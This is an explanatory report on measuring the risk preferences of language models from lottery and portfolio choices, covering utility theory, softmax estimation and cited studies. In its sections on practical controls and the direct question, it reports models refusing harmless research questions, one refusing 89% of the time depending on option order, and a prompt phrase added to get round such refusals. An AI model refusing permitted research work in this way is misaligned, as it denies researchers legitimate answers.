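# Risk preferences of frontier language models: how they are measured from lottery choices and whether they differ between developers

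## What a risk preference is, and what it means for a language model to show one

A risk preference is how much average gain someone will give up for a safer result, or how large a chance of loss they will accept for a bigger payoff, when payoffs are uncertain. Economists have long measured risk preferences in people by offering them pairs of gambles and recording which ones they take. Researchers now put the same kind of question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because households ask these models for advice on saving and investing and some firms let them make decisions on their own.

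Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the simple example of a choice between two portfolios. Portfolio A offers an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B offers 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how far returns typically stray from their average. In a year one standard deviation below average, A loses 5% and B loses 8%, while in a year one standard deviation above average, A gains 15% and B gains 32%.

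Neither answer is a mistake, because the better option in this menu (the set of options in one question) depends on how much extra spread is acceptable in exchange for seven more points of average return. A model that replies "A" or "B" has applied a trade-off between the two, even if nobody gave it one.

### Basic definitions

A lottery, in the technical sense, is an option for which the chooser knows the possible payoffs and their probabilities, or can reasonably act as if they did. A bet on roulette is an example. Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that a bet on a football match is not a lottery, because nobody knows the probability of events such as a midfielder getting a red card.

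In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offer models a lottery with a 50% chance of 20 units of an invented game currency and a 50% chance of nothing. Its expected value, which is the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 units. A risk-neutral chooser considers only the expected value, and so prefers a sure 11 units to the lottery and the lottery to a sure 9. A risk-averse chooser accepts some sure amounts below 10 instead of the lottery, while a risk-seeking chooser turns down some sure amounts above 10 to play it.

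The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the lottery. If a lottery has an expected value of 10 units and a certainty equivalent of 8, the chooser would give up 2 units of average payoff to avoid the risk. The risk premium is that difference as a share of the expected value, here (10 − 8) / 10, or 20%. A positive premium means risk aversion and a negative one means risk seeking. Mikaelson and colleagues report premiums for gambles over dollars with the opposite sign, so their figures appear below with the sign reversed.

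Expected utility theory accounts for the gap between 8 and 10 with a utility function, u, which assigns each payoff a number for its worth to the chooser. The value of a lottery is the probability-weighted sum of these numbers:

EU = p₁ · u(x₁) + p₂ · u(x₂) + …

If u(0) = 0, u(8) = 5 and u(20) = 10, the gamble has an expected utility of 5, the same as receiving 8 for certain. The first 8 units add as much utility as the next 12. A utility function is concave when each further unit adds less utility than the one before, and in expected utility theory, having a concave utility function is the same as being risk averse.

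Someone might refuse the gamble because they dislike risk itself or because a second ten units would be of little use to them, and the choice would look the same either way. Mikaelson and colleagues say they did not try to separate these explanations or to establish that models have coherent utilities at all. Philosophers also dispute whether it is irrational to dislike risk more than concave utility can account for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences.

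### Three families of utility function

To get from choices to a single number for risk aversion, a researcher has to assume a shape for u. Constant relative risk aversion is the usual starting point in economics:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), with u(x) = ln x when r = 1

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), a laboratory study of lottery choices with cash prizes, uses this form to classify people as risk seeking (r below zero), risk neutral (r at zero) or risk averse (r above zero). At r = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the payoff, so the certainty equivalent of the 20-or-nothing gamble is 5 units and the premium is 50%. The premium would still be 50% if the prize were 20 million, because multiplying every payoff by the same factor leaves the choices unchanged. The form is unrealistic for gambles that might pay nothing once r reaches 1, because the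 utility of a zero payoff is then minus infinity and the chooser would take any positive sure amount instead.

Buchanan and Foster use quadratic utility, u(x) = x − βx². This form is convenient because the expected utility of a portfolio depends only on the expected return μ and the standard deviation σ, the two numbers on the menu: V = μ − β(μ² + σ²). In the opening example, the term in brackets is 125 for A and 544 for B, with returns in percentage points. B's extra 7 points of return outweigh its extra risk as long as β is below 7/419, or about 0.0167. A chooser with β = 0.01 takes B, and one with β = 0.02 takes A. Unlike r, β depends on the unit of payoff, and quadratic choosers grow more cautious as stakes rise. With β = 0.01, the premium is about 12% on 20 units or nothing and about 30% on 40 units or nothing. Above a payoff of 1/(2β), which is 50 here, more money lowers utility, so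 the form is best taken as an approximation over a limited range of payoffs.

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, departs from expected utility. It says that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo, give losses more weight than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and replace probabilities with decision weights (probability weighting). One reason to want such a theory is a result by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Stefánsson sets out. An expected-utility maximiser who at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. Loss aversion can explain the first refusal without implying the second, which is absurd. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues,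 2024) combined 607 estimates from studies in several disciplines and found that losses have, on average, 1.955 times the weight of gains. At that ratio, leaving the theory's other features aside, a person needs a possible gain of about $196 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

Probability weighting is a separate influence on choices under risk. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) allows different weighting functions for gains and for losses, and reviews evidence of a fourfold pattern in which people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss likely. The same person can therefore buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The 20-or-nothing gamble can reveal very little of this pattern because it has no losses and only even odds.

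### How a language model makes a choice

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random from them:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that is not learned in training. When a prompt demands "A" or "B" and almost all the probability falls on those two tokens, only the gap between their logits matters. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the model picks A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Near temperature zero it picks A every time. Temperature changes how often the model picks each option but not which one it favours, so a result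 such as "chose the safe option 73% of the time" partly reflects the temperature setting. Buchanan and Foster hold the temperature at 1. They also prove that the softmax rule is equivalent to the random utility model, a standard economic description of noisy choice.

How a developer releases a model determines what a researcher can observe. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and read the logits directly, so one run per menu is enough. Researchers reach models like GPT-4o and Claude through an API, an interface to the developer's servers that usually returns answers without the logits. They must therefore ask the same question many times and use the share of each answer to estimate its probability. Buchanan and Foster put each of their estimation menus to these models 20 times. This gives an imprecise estimate for any one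 menu. If the true probability is 73%, the share in 20 answers has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Their estimates become much more precise because they pool 400 menus, each in two orders. The repeated answers show the randomness of one chooser and should not be read as a sample of different people.

A model's choices can also depend on whether it writes out its reasoning first. In a direct answer the first token is the choice, which Buchanan and Foster compare to fast, intuitive judgement in people. A model that reasons in writing can calculate expected values and use them to choose. When Buchanan and Foster let four small open-weight models explain themselves first, the estimated β fell in two (from 0.0091 to 0.0050 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 in Ministral 3 8B) and rose in the other two. A direct answer is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would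 choose after reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues test current frontier models with reasoning at each provider's default setting, partly because users cannot switch it off in several of them. Their results are probably closer to what an ordinary user gets, while Buchanan and Foster's direct answers better isolate how a model chooses before any reasoning.

### Default, imitation and guess

The same lottery can measure different things, depending on the rest of the prompt. If the prompt contains no instruction about risk and no person to portray, the answer shows the model's default risk preference. If it includes a description of a character, the answer shows how the model imitates that character. If the model is asked what a particular user would want, the answer shows its guess about that user's preferences.

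A prompt can easily make a model imitate a risk preference. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tests one-line personas, such as "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the safer option," in a foraging game with a predator. The fitted risk parameter rose with the boldness of the wording, with a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 for two of the three sets of personas. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gambled as a rich, middling or poor character. The poor character reported a risk-seeking strategy in 85% of rounds and played sessions 34 times as long as the rich one's. But the prompts also told the rich character to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, and the poor one to "take calculated risks". The study reasonably points out that these instructions don't specify an effect of this size. It is still hard to say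 how much of the difference comes from simulating poverty and how much from following the instructions.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people and models in a simulated race to develop AI, favours the second reading. It concludes that an assigned risk persona works as a "high-salience behavioural instruction" and should not substitute for a stable human disposition, though it calls the comparison exploratory. Among the 341 human players, the risk preference that researchers elicited before the game had essentially no correlation with how often a player then made the unsafe move (r = −0.015), which suggests that measures of people's risk preferences also need caution.

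In one condition, Mikaelson and colleagues had the model choose for a human by estimating what that person would prefer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, valued the 20-or-nothing gamble at 9.6 units when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.5 both times. Kimi's lower figure may reflect either extra care with what belongs to someone else or a belief that people dislike risk, but we can't tell which from the choices alone.

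The rest of this report is about the default, because that is what people get when they delegate a decision without mentioning risk. The default is not sharply separated from the other categories, though. Buchanan and Foster's prompt refers to "your annual financial portfolio", but a language model has no portfolio. It might answer as a typical investor in its training text would, or give the answer the user seems to want. "Default" is therefore best understood as describing a prompt that specifies no attitude to risk, wherever the model's attitude comes from.

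A measured default does not establish that a model "has" preferences in any deeper sense. The economic tradition does not require a deeper sense for human choosers either. On the view Stefánsson describes, utility is only a numerical summary of a pattern of preference and need not correspond to anything the chooser recognises. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They treat a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so they can set aside whether the model is conscious or feels anything.

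They do hold that a choice should have consequences for the chooser, and they require models to carry out the tasks they pick. By that standard, most lottery questions elicit stated preferences, because the model receives no payoff whichever option it picks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that stated preferences and behaviour can diverge in language models, as they do in people. There is some reason to worry about this with lotteries in particular, because Holt and Laury found that multiplying hypothetical prizes by 20 or more barely changed people's choices, whereas the same increase in real cash made them sharply more risk-averse. There is no obvious way to run the cash version on a model, because a model has no use for money.

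## The choice tasks, and what counting the answers can show

Researchers have borrowed most of their tests for language models from experiments on people. In some tests the model answers with a letter, and in others with an amount of money or a description of itself. For the letter tests, the simplest score is a choice count, which is the number or share of times the model picks the safe option.

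### Holt and Laury's ten paired lotteries

The best-known test is the list of ten choices that Holt and Laury designed for their laboratory study. In each choice, option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher payoff rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth, in steps of 10 percentage points. A is the safe option because its two payoffs are close together.

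In the first row, A is worth $1.17 more than B on average. The difference falls to $0.16 by the fourth row, and in the fifth B is worth $0.18 more than A. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A four times and then switches to B, while a risk-averse person switches later. Everyone should choose B in the last row, where B is certain to pay $3.85 and A is certain to pay $2.00.

The score is the number of A choices. To convert it into r, the parameter of constant relative risk aversion, we calculate the r at which a chooser would be indifferent between A and B in each row. For example, a chooser with r = 0.5 (square-root utility) takes A in the sixth row, where A has an expected utility of 1.354 and B has 1.304. The chooser switches to B in the seventh row, where the figures are 1.369 and 1.468, and so makes six safe choices. Any r between 0.41 and 0.68 gives the same answers.

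| Safe choices | Implied r | Holt and Laury's label | Share of people, low real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | very risk loving | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | risk loving | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | risk neutral | 26% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse | 26% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk averse | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | very risk averse | 13% |
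| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | highly risk averse | 3% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | stay in bed | 1% |

These ranges are wide. A chooser with r = 0.42 and one with r = 0.67 both make six safe choices, but the first would value a 50% chance of 20 units at about 6.1 units and the second at about 2.4.

Most of the people in the study switched from A to B once and stayed there, but 28 of 212 went back to A at least once in the first round. Holt and Laury counted A choices anyway, because even these people usually had a clear dividing point with a few errors on either side. A researcher who uses the same count for a language model needs to check that the model's choices also have a clear dividing point.

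In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the list to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, as a series of consecutive questions. The prompt told the model to play a survey respondent of a given age, gender, education, income and city, and to compare expected income with potential risks before answering. The researchers wanted to predict the choices of 145 people in Nanjing who had answered the same list, so the models' answers show how well a model imitates someone but are weak evidence of its default risk preferences. Models' training data also contains a great deal about experiments like this one, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that this makes hypothetical choices about money especially likely to reflect human attitudes.

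### The certainty-equivalent ladder

A ladder holds the gamble fixed and varies the sure amount offered against it. In their base item, Mikaelson and colleagues tell the model that it is playing a choice game and offer it a choice between exactly 5 tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of none. (Tokens here are the game's currency, not pieces of text.) They ask the model to assess internally which option is better for it and to answer "A" or "B" in a fixed format. The other questions raise the sure amount one token at a time, up to 15. With 50 answers to each of the eleven questions, one ladder takes 550 answers.

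For each sure amount x, the researchers compute the share of answers that take it over the gamble. They then fit a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x)))

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, or −b₀/b₁. If a model usually chooses the gamble over a sure 7 tokens but usually takes a sure 8, the curve crosses 50% between 7 and 8. The exact point depends on how often the model chose each option at all eleven amounts.

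GPT-5.6 Sol and the other models that the study classes as risk-neutral score about 9.5, although the gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. They choose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens, and a sure 11 tokens over the gamble. At 10 the two options have the same expected value, and these models take the sure amount. Their share of sure choices therefore jumps from 0% at 9 tokens to 100% at 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between. A risk-neutral model that always gambled at 10 would score 10.5, and one that chose at random there would score 10.

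A score of 9.5 is consistent with both exact risk neutrality and some risk aversion, so it shouldn't be read as a risk premium of 5%. A model with a certainty equivalent of 9.1 would give the same eleven answers as a risk-neutral one. Mikaelson and colleagues' 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 9.02 to 9.98. Under constant relative risk aversion, every r from zero to about 0.13 fits.

Smaller steps reduce this uncertainty. For gambles over dollars, Mikaelson and colleagues use 41 sure amounts, in steps of 2.5% of the gamble's expected value. Their prompt for these gambles also states the expected value and asks for reasoning before the answer, whereas Holt and Laury left expected payoffs out of their instructions. A model given the expected value can answer by simply comparing it with the sure amount, which might make its answers closer to risk-neutral.

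Asking for the certainty equivalent outright would take much less work. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) does something close to this. Its prompt gives the model $100 in capital, describes a gamble that can pay $100, $50 or nothing, and asks for the most the model would pay to take part, as a single number. But Holt and Laury point to earlier work in which people asked for high prices to sell a gamble and offered low prices to buy one, which made them look risk-seeking as sellers and risk-averse as buyers. Holt and Laury used choices to avoid this problem. Models may have it too, since they learned from what people write.

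### The investment task and the direct question

In the investment task, the model chooses how much to invest in a risky asset. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, told 30 models that they had $10 and could invest any part of it, with a 50% chance of doubling the investment and a 50% chance of losing it all. They asked each model 100 times and treated a larger investment as a sign of greater risk appetite.

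The problem with this version is that the asset's average return is zero. A dollar invested becomes $2 or nothing with equal chance, so the model's expected wealth is $10 whatever it answers. A risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer one amount over another, and anyone with a concave utility function should invest nothing, however slight their risk aversion. The models' average investments ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. These averages give a ranking of models from cautious to bold, but an answer of $5 doesn't correspond to any degree of risk aversion.

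With a better asset, the amounts invested would indicate how risk-averse the chooser is. If the asset either tripled the investment or lost it, a risk-neutral chooser would invest all $10, one with r = 0.5 would invest $5, and one with r = 1 would invest $2.50.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models directly about their attitude to risk. The prompt told the model to choose between risk-loving, risk-neutral and risk-averse, and to answer "as an investor but not a language model Assistant". They added that phrase because many models otherwise refused, saying that a language model has no attitude to risk. They asked each model 180 times, shuffling the three labels each time, and sorted the replies into the three attitudes and "denial".

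The phrase makes the question easier to answer but turns it into a request to play an investor. Even a sincere reply gives only a label, and two models that both describe themselves as "risk-averse" may differ greatly in how much they would give up to avoid a gamble. The labels carry some information, since models that usually called themselves risk-loving invested about $1.55 more of the $10 than the others. The direct question seems reasonable as a check on a choice task but is a poor replacement for one.

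### Return-and-deviation menus

Buchanan and Foster tell the model that it has two options for its annual financial portfolio, describe each by its expected return and standard deviation, and ask for only "A" or "B". The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so that the next token is the choice.

Expected returns run from 2% to 18% in steps of one point, and standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of five. That makes 170 portfolios and 14,365 possible pairs. To estimate risk aversion, the researchers leave out pairs in which one portfolio has both the higher return and the lower standard deviation, because any risk-averse chooser would pick that portfolio. They then select the remaining pairs that best separate the effect of return from the effect of risk.

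The format is compact and resembles the way people often discuss investments, but a mean and a standard deviation do not fix a payoff distribution. All three of these portfolios have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%:

- an even chance of gaining 40% or losing 20%
- a 90% chance of gaining 20% and a 10% chance of losing 80%
- a 10% chance of doubling the money and a 90% chance of no change

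The three investments would look identical on the menu, but someone saving for retirement might well accept the first and refuse the second. An investor with logarithmic utility (r = 1) who put everything they have into one of them would value it the same as a sure return of about 5.8%, 0.3% or 7.2%, respectively.

In some cases, the mean and standard deviation are all a chooser needs. Under quadratic utility, which Buchanan and Foster assume, nothing else about the distribution affects expected utility. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the two numbers are also enough for any expected-utility chooser when every gamble has two equally likely outcomes, because the outcomes are then the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. Their own gambles have this form, so the two numbers give the model the whole distribution.

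A model that reads a return-and-deviation menu has to assume a shape for each portfolio's distribution of returns, perhaps a bell curve. A bell curve cannot be quite right for the riskiest portfolios, because with a mean of 10% and a deviation of 55% it implies a chance of about 2% of losing more than the entire investment. Two models with the same attitude to risk might therefore answer differently because they assume different distributions.

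### Practical controls

A model that answers several questions in one conversation can read its earlier answers and may repeat them to stay consistent. Buchanan and Foster start a new session for every question. Mikaelson and colleagues also present each choice on its own and give no hint that other sure amounts exist, so the model can't use the range of amounts to judge what is reasonable. People in experiments usually see all the rows together, so the comparison with them is less exact, but if the model's answers are consistent, it isn't because the model could see and copy earlier ones.

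Twenty answers to a single menu of lotteries give only a rough estimate of how often a model chooses each option. Even with 50 answers, the standard error of a share near one half is about 7 percentage points. Repeating the question does not correct a flaw in it, since a misleading sentence affects every answer equally.

Many models favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. A mirrored menu, which is the same menu with the two options swapped, can be used to correct for this. Suppose a model takes the safe option 90% of the time when it is A and 60% of the time when it is B. The average of 75% is a fairer measure than either figure, and the gap between them measures the bias. (Where logits are available, Buchanan and Foster correct those instead.) Both figures should be kept along with the average, because a model that always answers "A" would average exactly 50% and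 so look indifferent.

Models sometimes give invalid answers, either by refusing or by replying with something other than a permitted letter. Buchanan and Foster estimate risk aversion from valid answers only and separately report how often each model gives one. Some invalid answers are harmless, such as an asterisk that begins bold type. Dropping these has little effect on the estimate if they are equally common on every menu.

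Refusals are more troublesome because they can depend on which option comes first. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so often. On a question about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. If researchers asked 100 times in each order and kept only the valid answers, 99 of the 110 would come from the menu with the sure option first, so the mirrored menu would no longer balance out the effect of order.

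Ouyang and colleagues replaced refusals on the investment question with the model's average answer. This leaves the average unchanged but makes its standard error too small, by half if the model refuses half the time. Refusals may also be related to the attitude researchers want to measure. Across the 30 models, investment was about $1.21 lower for every 100 denials on the direct question, so a study that ignores refusals may lose evidence about the most cautious models.

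Valid answers can still show that a model isn't doing the task. For their overall risk profiles, Mikaelson and colleagues discard a ladder if the model chooses the sure amount noticeably less often as that amount rises, if its certainty equivalent lies at the end of the ladder, or if it takes the worst sure amount or turns down the best one. In a comparison of models from seven developers, these rules removed 16 of 147 ladders for the older models and 6 of 147 for the newer ones.

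Alibaba's Qwen3-8B shows why such rules matter. In dollar gambles with a wide spread, it always chose the sure amount, even the lowest on the ladder. A simple count of those answers would rank it among the most risk-averse models tested, yet it scored a neutral 9.5 on the token ladder. The researchers treat its dollar answers as unusable.

### How counts mislead

A model that ignores Holt and Laury's list and answers at random picks the safe option in five of the ten rows on average. A risk-neutral chooser makes four safe choices, so the table above classes the random model as slightly risk averse even though it has no attitude to risk. More passes through the list only make this error look more certain. One pass could easily give a count of 3 or 7, but the average of 50 passes would have a standard error of just 0.22.

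On the token ladder, the same random model would appear risk-neutral because it would take the sure amount in 5.5 of the eleven questions on average. A risk-neutral chooser takes it in five or six, depending on how it breaks the tie at 10.

Suppose the model always answers "A". If the safe option is always A, the count of safe choices is ten and the model falls in the "stay in bed" category. If the safe option is always B, the count is zero and the model is classified as highly risk loving. Mirroring brings the average to five. This avoids the extreme classifications, but the model still looks slightly risk averse even though its answers don't depend on the payoffs.

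A researcher can detect both models from the pattern of their answers. There are 1,024 ways to answer ten questions with two options each, and only 11 of them never switch from B back to A. A random model would produce one of these about 1% of the time. The model that always says "A" also produces one, but it gets the last row wrong by choosing $2.00 over $3.85. On a ladder, once the researcher had averaged the two orders, either model would choose the sure option near 50% of the time at every amount, so there would be no switch to locate.

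Real models are rarely this bad, but partial noise distorts counts in the same way. If a chooser who would otherwise make seven safe choices answers half the questions at random, the average count falls to six. For a risk-neutral chooser, the same amount of noise raises the average from 4 to 4.5. Noise moves average counts towards five, so two models with the same attitude to risk can have different counts because one answers more erratically.

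Counts also depend on which menus the researcher chose. A chooser with quadratic utility and β = 0.005 would take a portfolio with a 12% return and a 20% deviation over a safer one with a 5% return and a 10% deviation, but would take the safer one over a portfolio with a 7% return and a 40% deviation. This chooser would make 20% safe choices in a test with 80 menus like the first and 20 like the second, and 80% if the proportions were reversed. Safe-choice rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same menus.

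Even when a careful chooser's answers give a clean count of safe choices, inferring risk aversion from it requires an assumption about the shape of utility. Goeree and García-Pola (2023) tested that assumption on 72 people in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*. Participants first answered a version of Holt and Laury's list with payoffs about ten times as large, and 69% made five or more safe choices, a share similar to that in earlier studies.

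The participants then chose between lotteries with equal averages but different spreads. In one choice, the first lottery had a 16% chance of paying $16. In the second lottery, 4 percentage points of that chance went to a $1 prize and 12 to a $21 prize, and the rest was unchanged. The averages are equal because 4 × 1 + 12 × 21 = 16 × 16. Anyone with a concave utility function prefers the first lottery. In a companion choice, which spreads out the chance of winning $21, they also prefer the lottery with less spread. Only 30% of the pairs of answers passed both tests, and people with high counts on Holt and Laury's list did no better than people with low counts.

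Goeree and García-Pola show that utility functions that are neither concave nor convex can produce any number of safe choices from zero to nine. Someone might, for example, see little difference between $16 and $21 but care a great deal about avoiding $1 and about winning $38.50. The r values in the table assume that nobody has such preferences. The experiment is fairly small, and only two of its 72 participants answered all six versions of the test consistently, so some of the failures may reflect a departure from expected utility rather than an unusual utility function. In either case, converting a count to a value of r assumes a theory of choice that cannot be tested from the count alone.

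## From choices to a risk-aversion parameter

A count of safe choices mixes a language model's attitude to risk with the randomness of its answers. Structural estimation separates the two by fitting a utility function, which describes the language model's preferences, together with a model of noise, which describes how often it picks the option with the lower utility. Ignoring noise can bias estimates even in studies of people. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that ignoring decision errors on one complex but commonly used task biases the median person's estimated risk aversion by 50%.

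### From random utility to the softmax rule

The random utility model starts with a chooser who attaches a fixed utility, u, to each option. At every choice a new random shock, ε, adds to or subtracts from each utility, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total:

U_A = u_A + τ · ε_A and U_B = u_B + τ · ε_B

The number τ sets the size of the shocks. Option A wins whenever ε_B − ε_A is smaller than (u_A − u_B)/τ, which we can call d. To turn this into a probability we need a distribution for the shocks. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell shape in which a shock falls below the value e with probability exp(−exp(−e)). The rest takes three steps:

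1. Hold A's shock at some value e. A then wins if B's shock is below d + e, which has probability exp(−exp(−(d + e))).
2. Multiply this by the density of A's shock at e, which is exp(−e) · exp(−exp(−e)), and integrate over all values of e.
3. Substitute t = exp(−e). The integral becomes ∫ exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) dt from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

The result is the logit choice rule:

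P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ)) = exp(u_A/τ) / (exp(u_A/τ) + exp(u_B/τ))

This is the softmax rule with utilities in place of logits, and τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster extend the argument to a whole vocabulary of tokens. The ratio of A's probability to B's depends only on the gap between their logits, so other tokens do not affect it. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B, but its odds of A against B still follow the formula.

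Economists assume Gumbel shocks in human choices largely for convenience. When a language model answers directly, the form of the noise is known, because the software draws the next token from exactly the logit probabilities that Gumbel shocks imply (unless another setting, such as a cut-off for unlikely tokens, changes them).

The equivalence does not show that the model has preferences. Softmax turns any logits into probabilities, including those of a model that ignores the payoffs and responds only to the length of the prompt. To read logits as utilities, Buchanan and Foster assume that for each option i

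u_i = κ · V_i + ζ

where V is the utility of the option and κ is the scale parameter, which converts utility into logits. The last term, ζ, is the same for both options on a menu, so it drops out of the comparison. The assumption that matters is that the same V and the same κ apply to every menu. It could be false, and the axiom tests in the next section are one way to check it.

The equivalence also weakens if the model reasons in writing before it answers, and the logit rule becomes only an approximation, as it is for people. The probability of choosing A is then an average over all the texts the model might write, each of which leads to different logits for the final letter. If half of those texts lead to a near-certain A and half to a near-certain B, the model chooses A about 50% of the time, even though it is not close to indifferent after any of them.

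### The two estimators

With V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), the logit gap between two portfolios is

gap = κ · Δμ − κβ · ΔR

Here Δμ is the difference in expected return, and ΔR is the difference in the average squared return, σ² + μ². The researcher can calculate both from the menu and only has to estimate the two multipliers, κ and κβ.

For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the logit gap between A and B directly and remove position bias from it. Suppose a model's logit is 1.5 higher for one portfolio than for the other, and the label A adds 0.4 to whichever portfolio carries it. The gap between A and B is 1.9 when the preferred portfolio is A, and −1.1 in the mirrored menu, where the labels are swapped. Half the difference between these gaps is 1.5, the part due to the portfolios. They then run an ordinary linear regression of the corrected gaps on Δμ and ΔR, using 680 menus and their mirrors.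 The slope on Δμ estimates κ, and the slope on ΔR estimates −κβ.

For models available only through an API, they use maximum likelihood. Any pair of values for κ and β implies a probability of answering "A" on each menu, and therefore a probability for the whole record of answers. The estimates are the values that make this record most probable. If a model gives n valid answers on a menu, Y of them "A", and the formula predicts a share p, the quantity to maximise is

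Σ [Y · ln p + (n − Y) · ln(1 − p)]

with the sum running over menus. A constant added to the predicted gap absorbs the average advantage of the label A. The estimate for one model rests on up to 16,000 answers.

In sampled answers the temperature divides both slopes, so they are κ/τ and −κβ/τ. The risk-aversion parameter is the ratio of the two with the sign reversed:

β = (κβ/τ) / (κ/τ)

Suppose the slopes are 0.4 on return and −0.0016 on the risk term. Their ratio gives β = 0.004. Doubling the temperature would halve the slopes to 0.2 and −0.0008 and leave β unchanged. A researcher who doesn't know the temperature can therefore still estimate β, but not κ, because the answers determine only κ/τ.

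The accuracy of the ratio of slopes depends on the menus used to estimate it. If every menu offered the same extra return per unit of extra risk, the two slopes could not be estimated separately. Menus near indifference also provide much more information than easy ones. An answer's weight in the likelihood is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model picks a given option, so an answer on a menu where the model picks one option 95% of the time counts about a fifth as much as an answer on an evenly balanced menu.

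### What estimation adds to a count

Suppose option A returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and option B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The risk term, which is the average squared return, is 436 for A and 1,369 for B. B returns 6 percentage points more and its risk term is 933 higher, so the break-even β is 6/933, or about 0.0064. A second menu pairs the same A with a riskier B that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 45%. The break-even β for this menu is 6/1,733, or about 0.0035.

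Buchanan and Foster do not report choice shares for these menus, but their estimates imply the following:

| Model | β | κ | Picks B at 35% deviation | Picks B at 45% deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 91% | 27% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 71% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 45% | 9% |

Gemini and Claude have the same estimated risk aversion, and on the first menu both have a utility gap of about 2.27 in favour of B. Gemini follows the gap more reliably, so it picks B more often. Counting B choices on this menu would rank Gemini as the boldest model, Claude second and GPT-4o third. On the second menu the utility gap is negative, so Gemini picks B less often than Claude and their ranking reverses. GPT-4o and Claude have almost the same κ, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from β.

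In principle, two menus are enough to calculate κ and β from the shares. Claude's 71% and 41% correspond to log odds of about 0.89 and −0.37. Both menus have the same Δμ, so the difference of 1.26 must come from the 800 extra units of the risk term, and κβ is 1.26/800, or 0.00157. Substituting this into either equation gives κ = 0.39 and β = 0.004. The same calculation for Gemini gives the same β and a κ of about 1.04.

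The paper's main table rounds β to three decimals, so the true value could be between 0.0035 and 0.0045. Across that range, Gemini's first share runs from 87% to 95% and Claude's from 67% to 75%. Gemini's κ also has a standard error of 0.192, which on its own allows a share between about 82% and 96%. Neither source of error closes the gap between the two models.

### β in familiar units

Because β depends on the unit of payoff, it is easier to interpret once converted into relative risk aversion, the quantity that r measures. Buchanan and Foster do not make the conversion, but it follows from their utility function if we treat the portfolio as the investor's entire wealth. At a return of x percent, relative risk aversion is

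200β · (1 + x/100) / (1 − 2βx)

At a return of zero this is 200β. The lowest published estimate of β is 0.0031, for Qwen3-8B, which gives about 0.6. The highest is 0.0114, for Ministral 3 8B, which gives about 2.3. An investor with logarithmic utility has a value of 1, within this range. Holt and Laury's labels don't apply to these figures, because their r is calculated as if a prize of a few dollars were the person's whole wealth.

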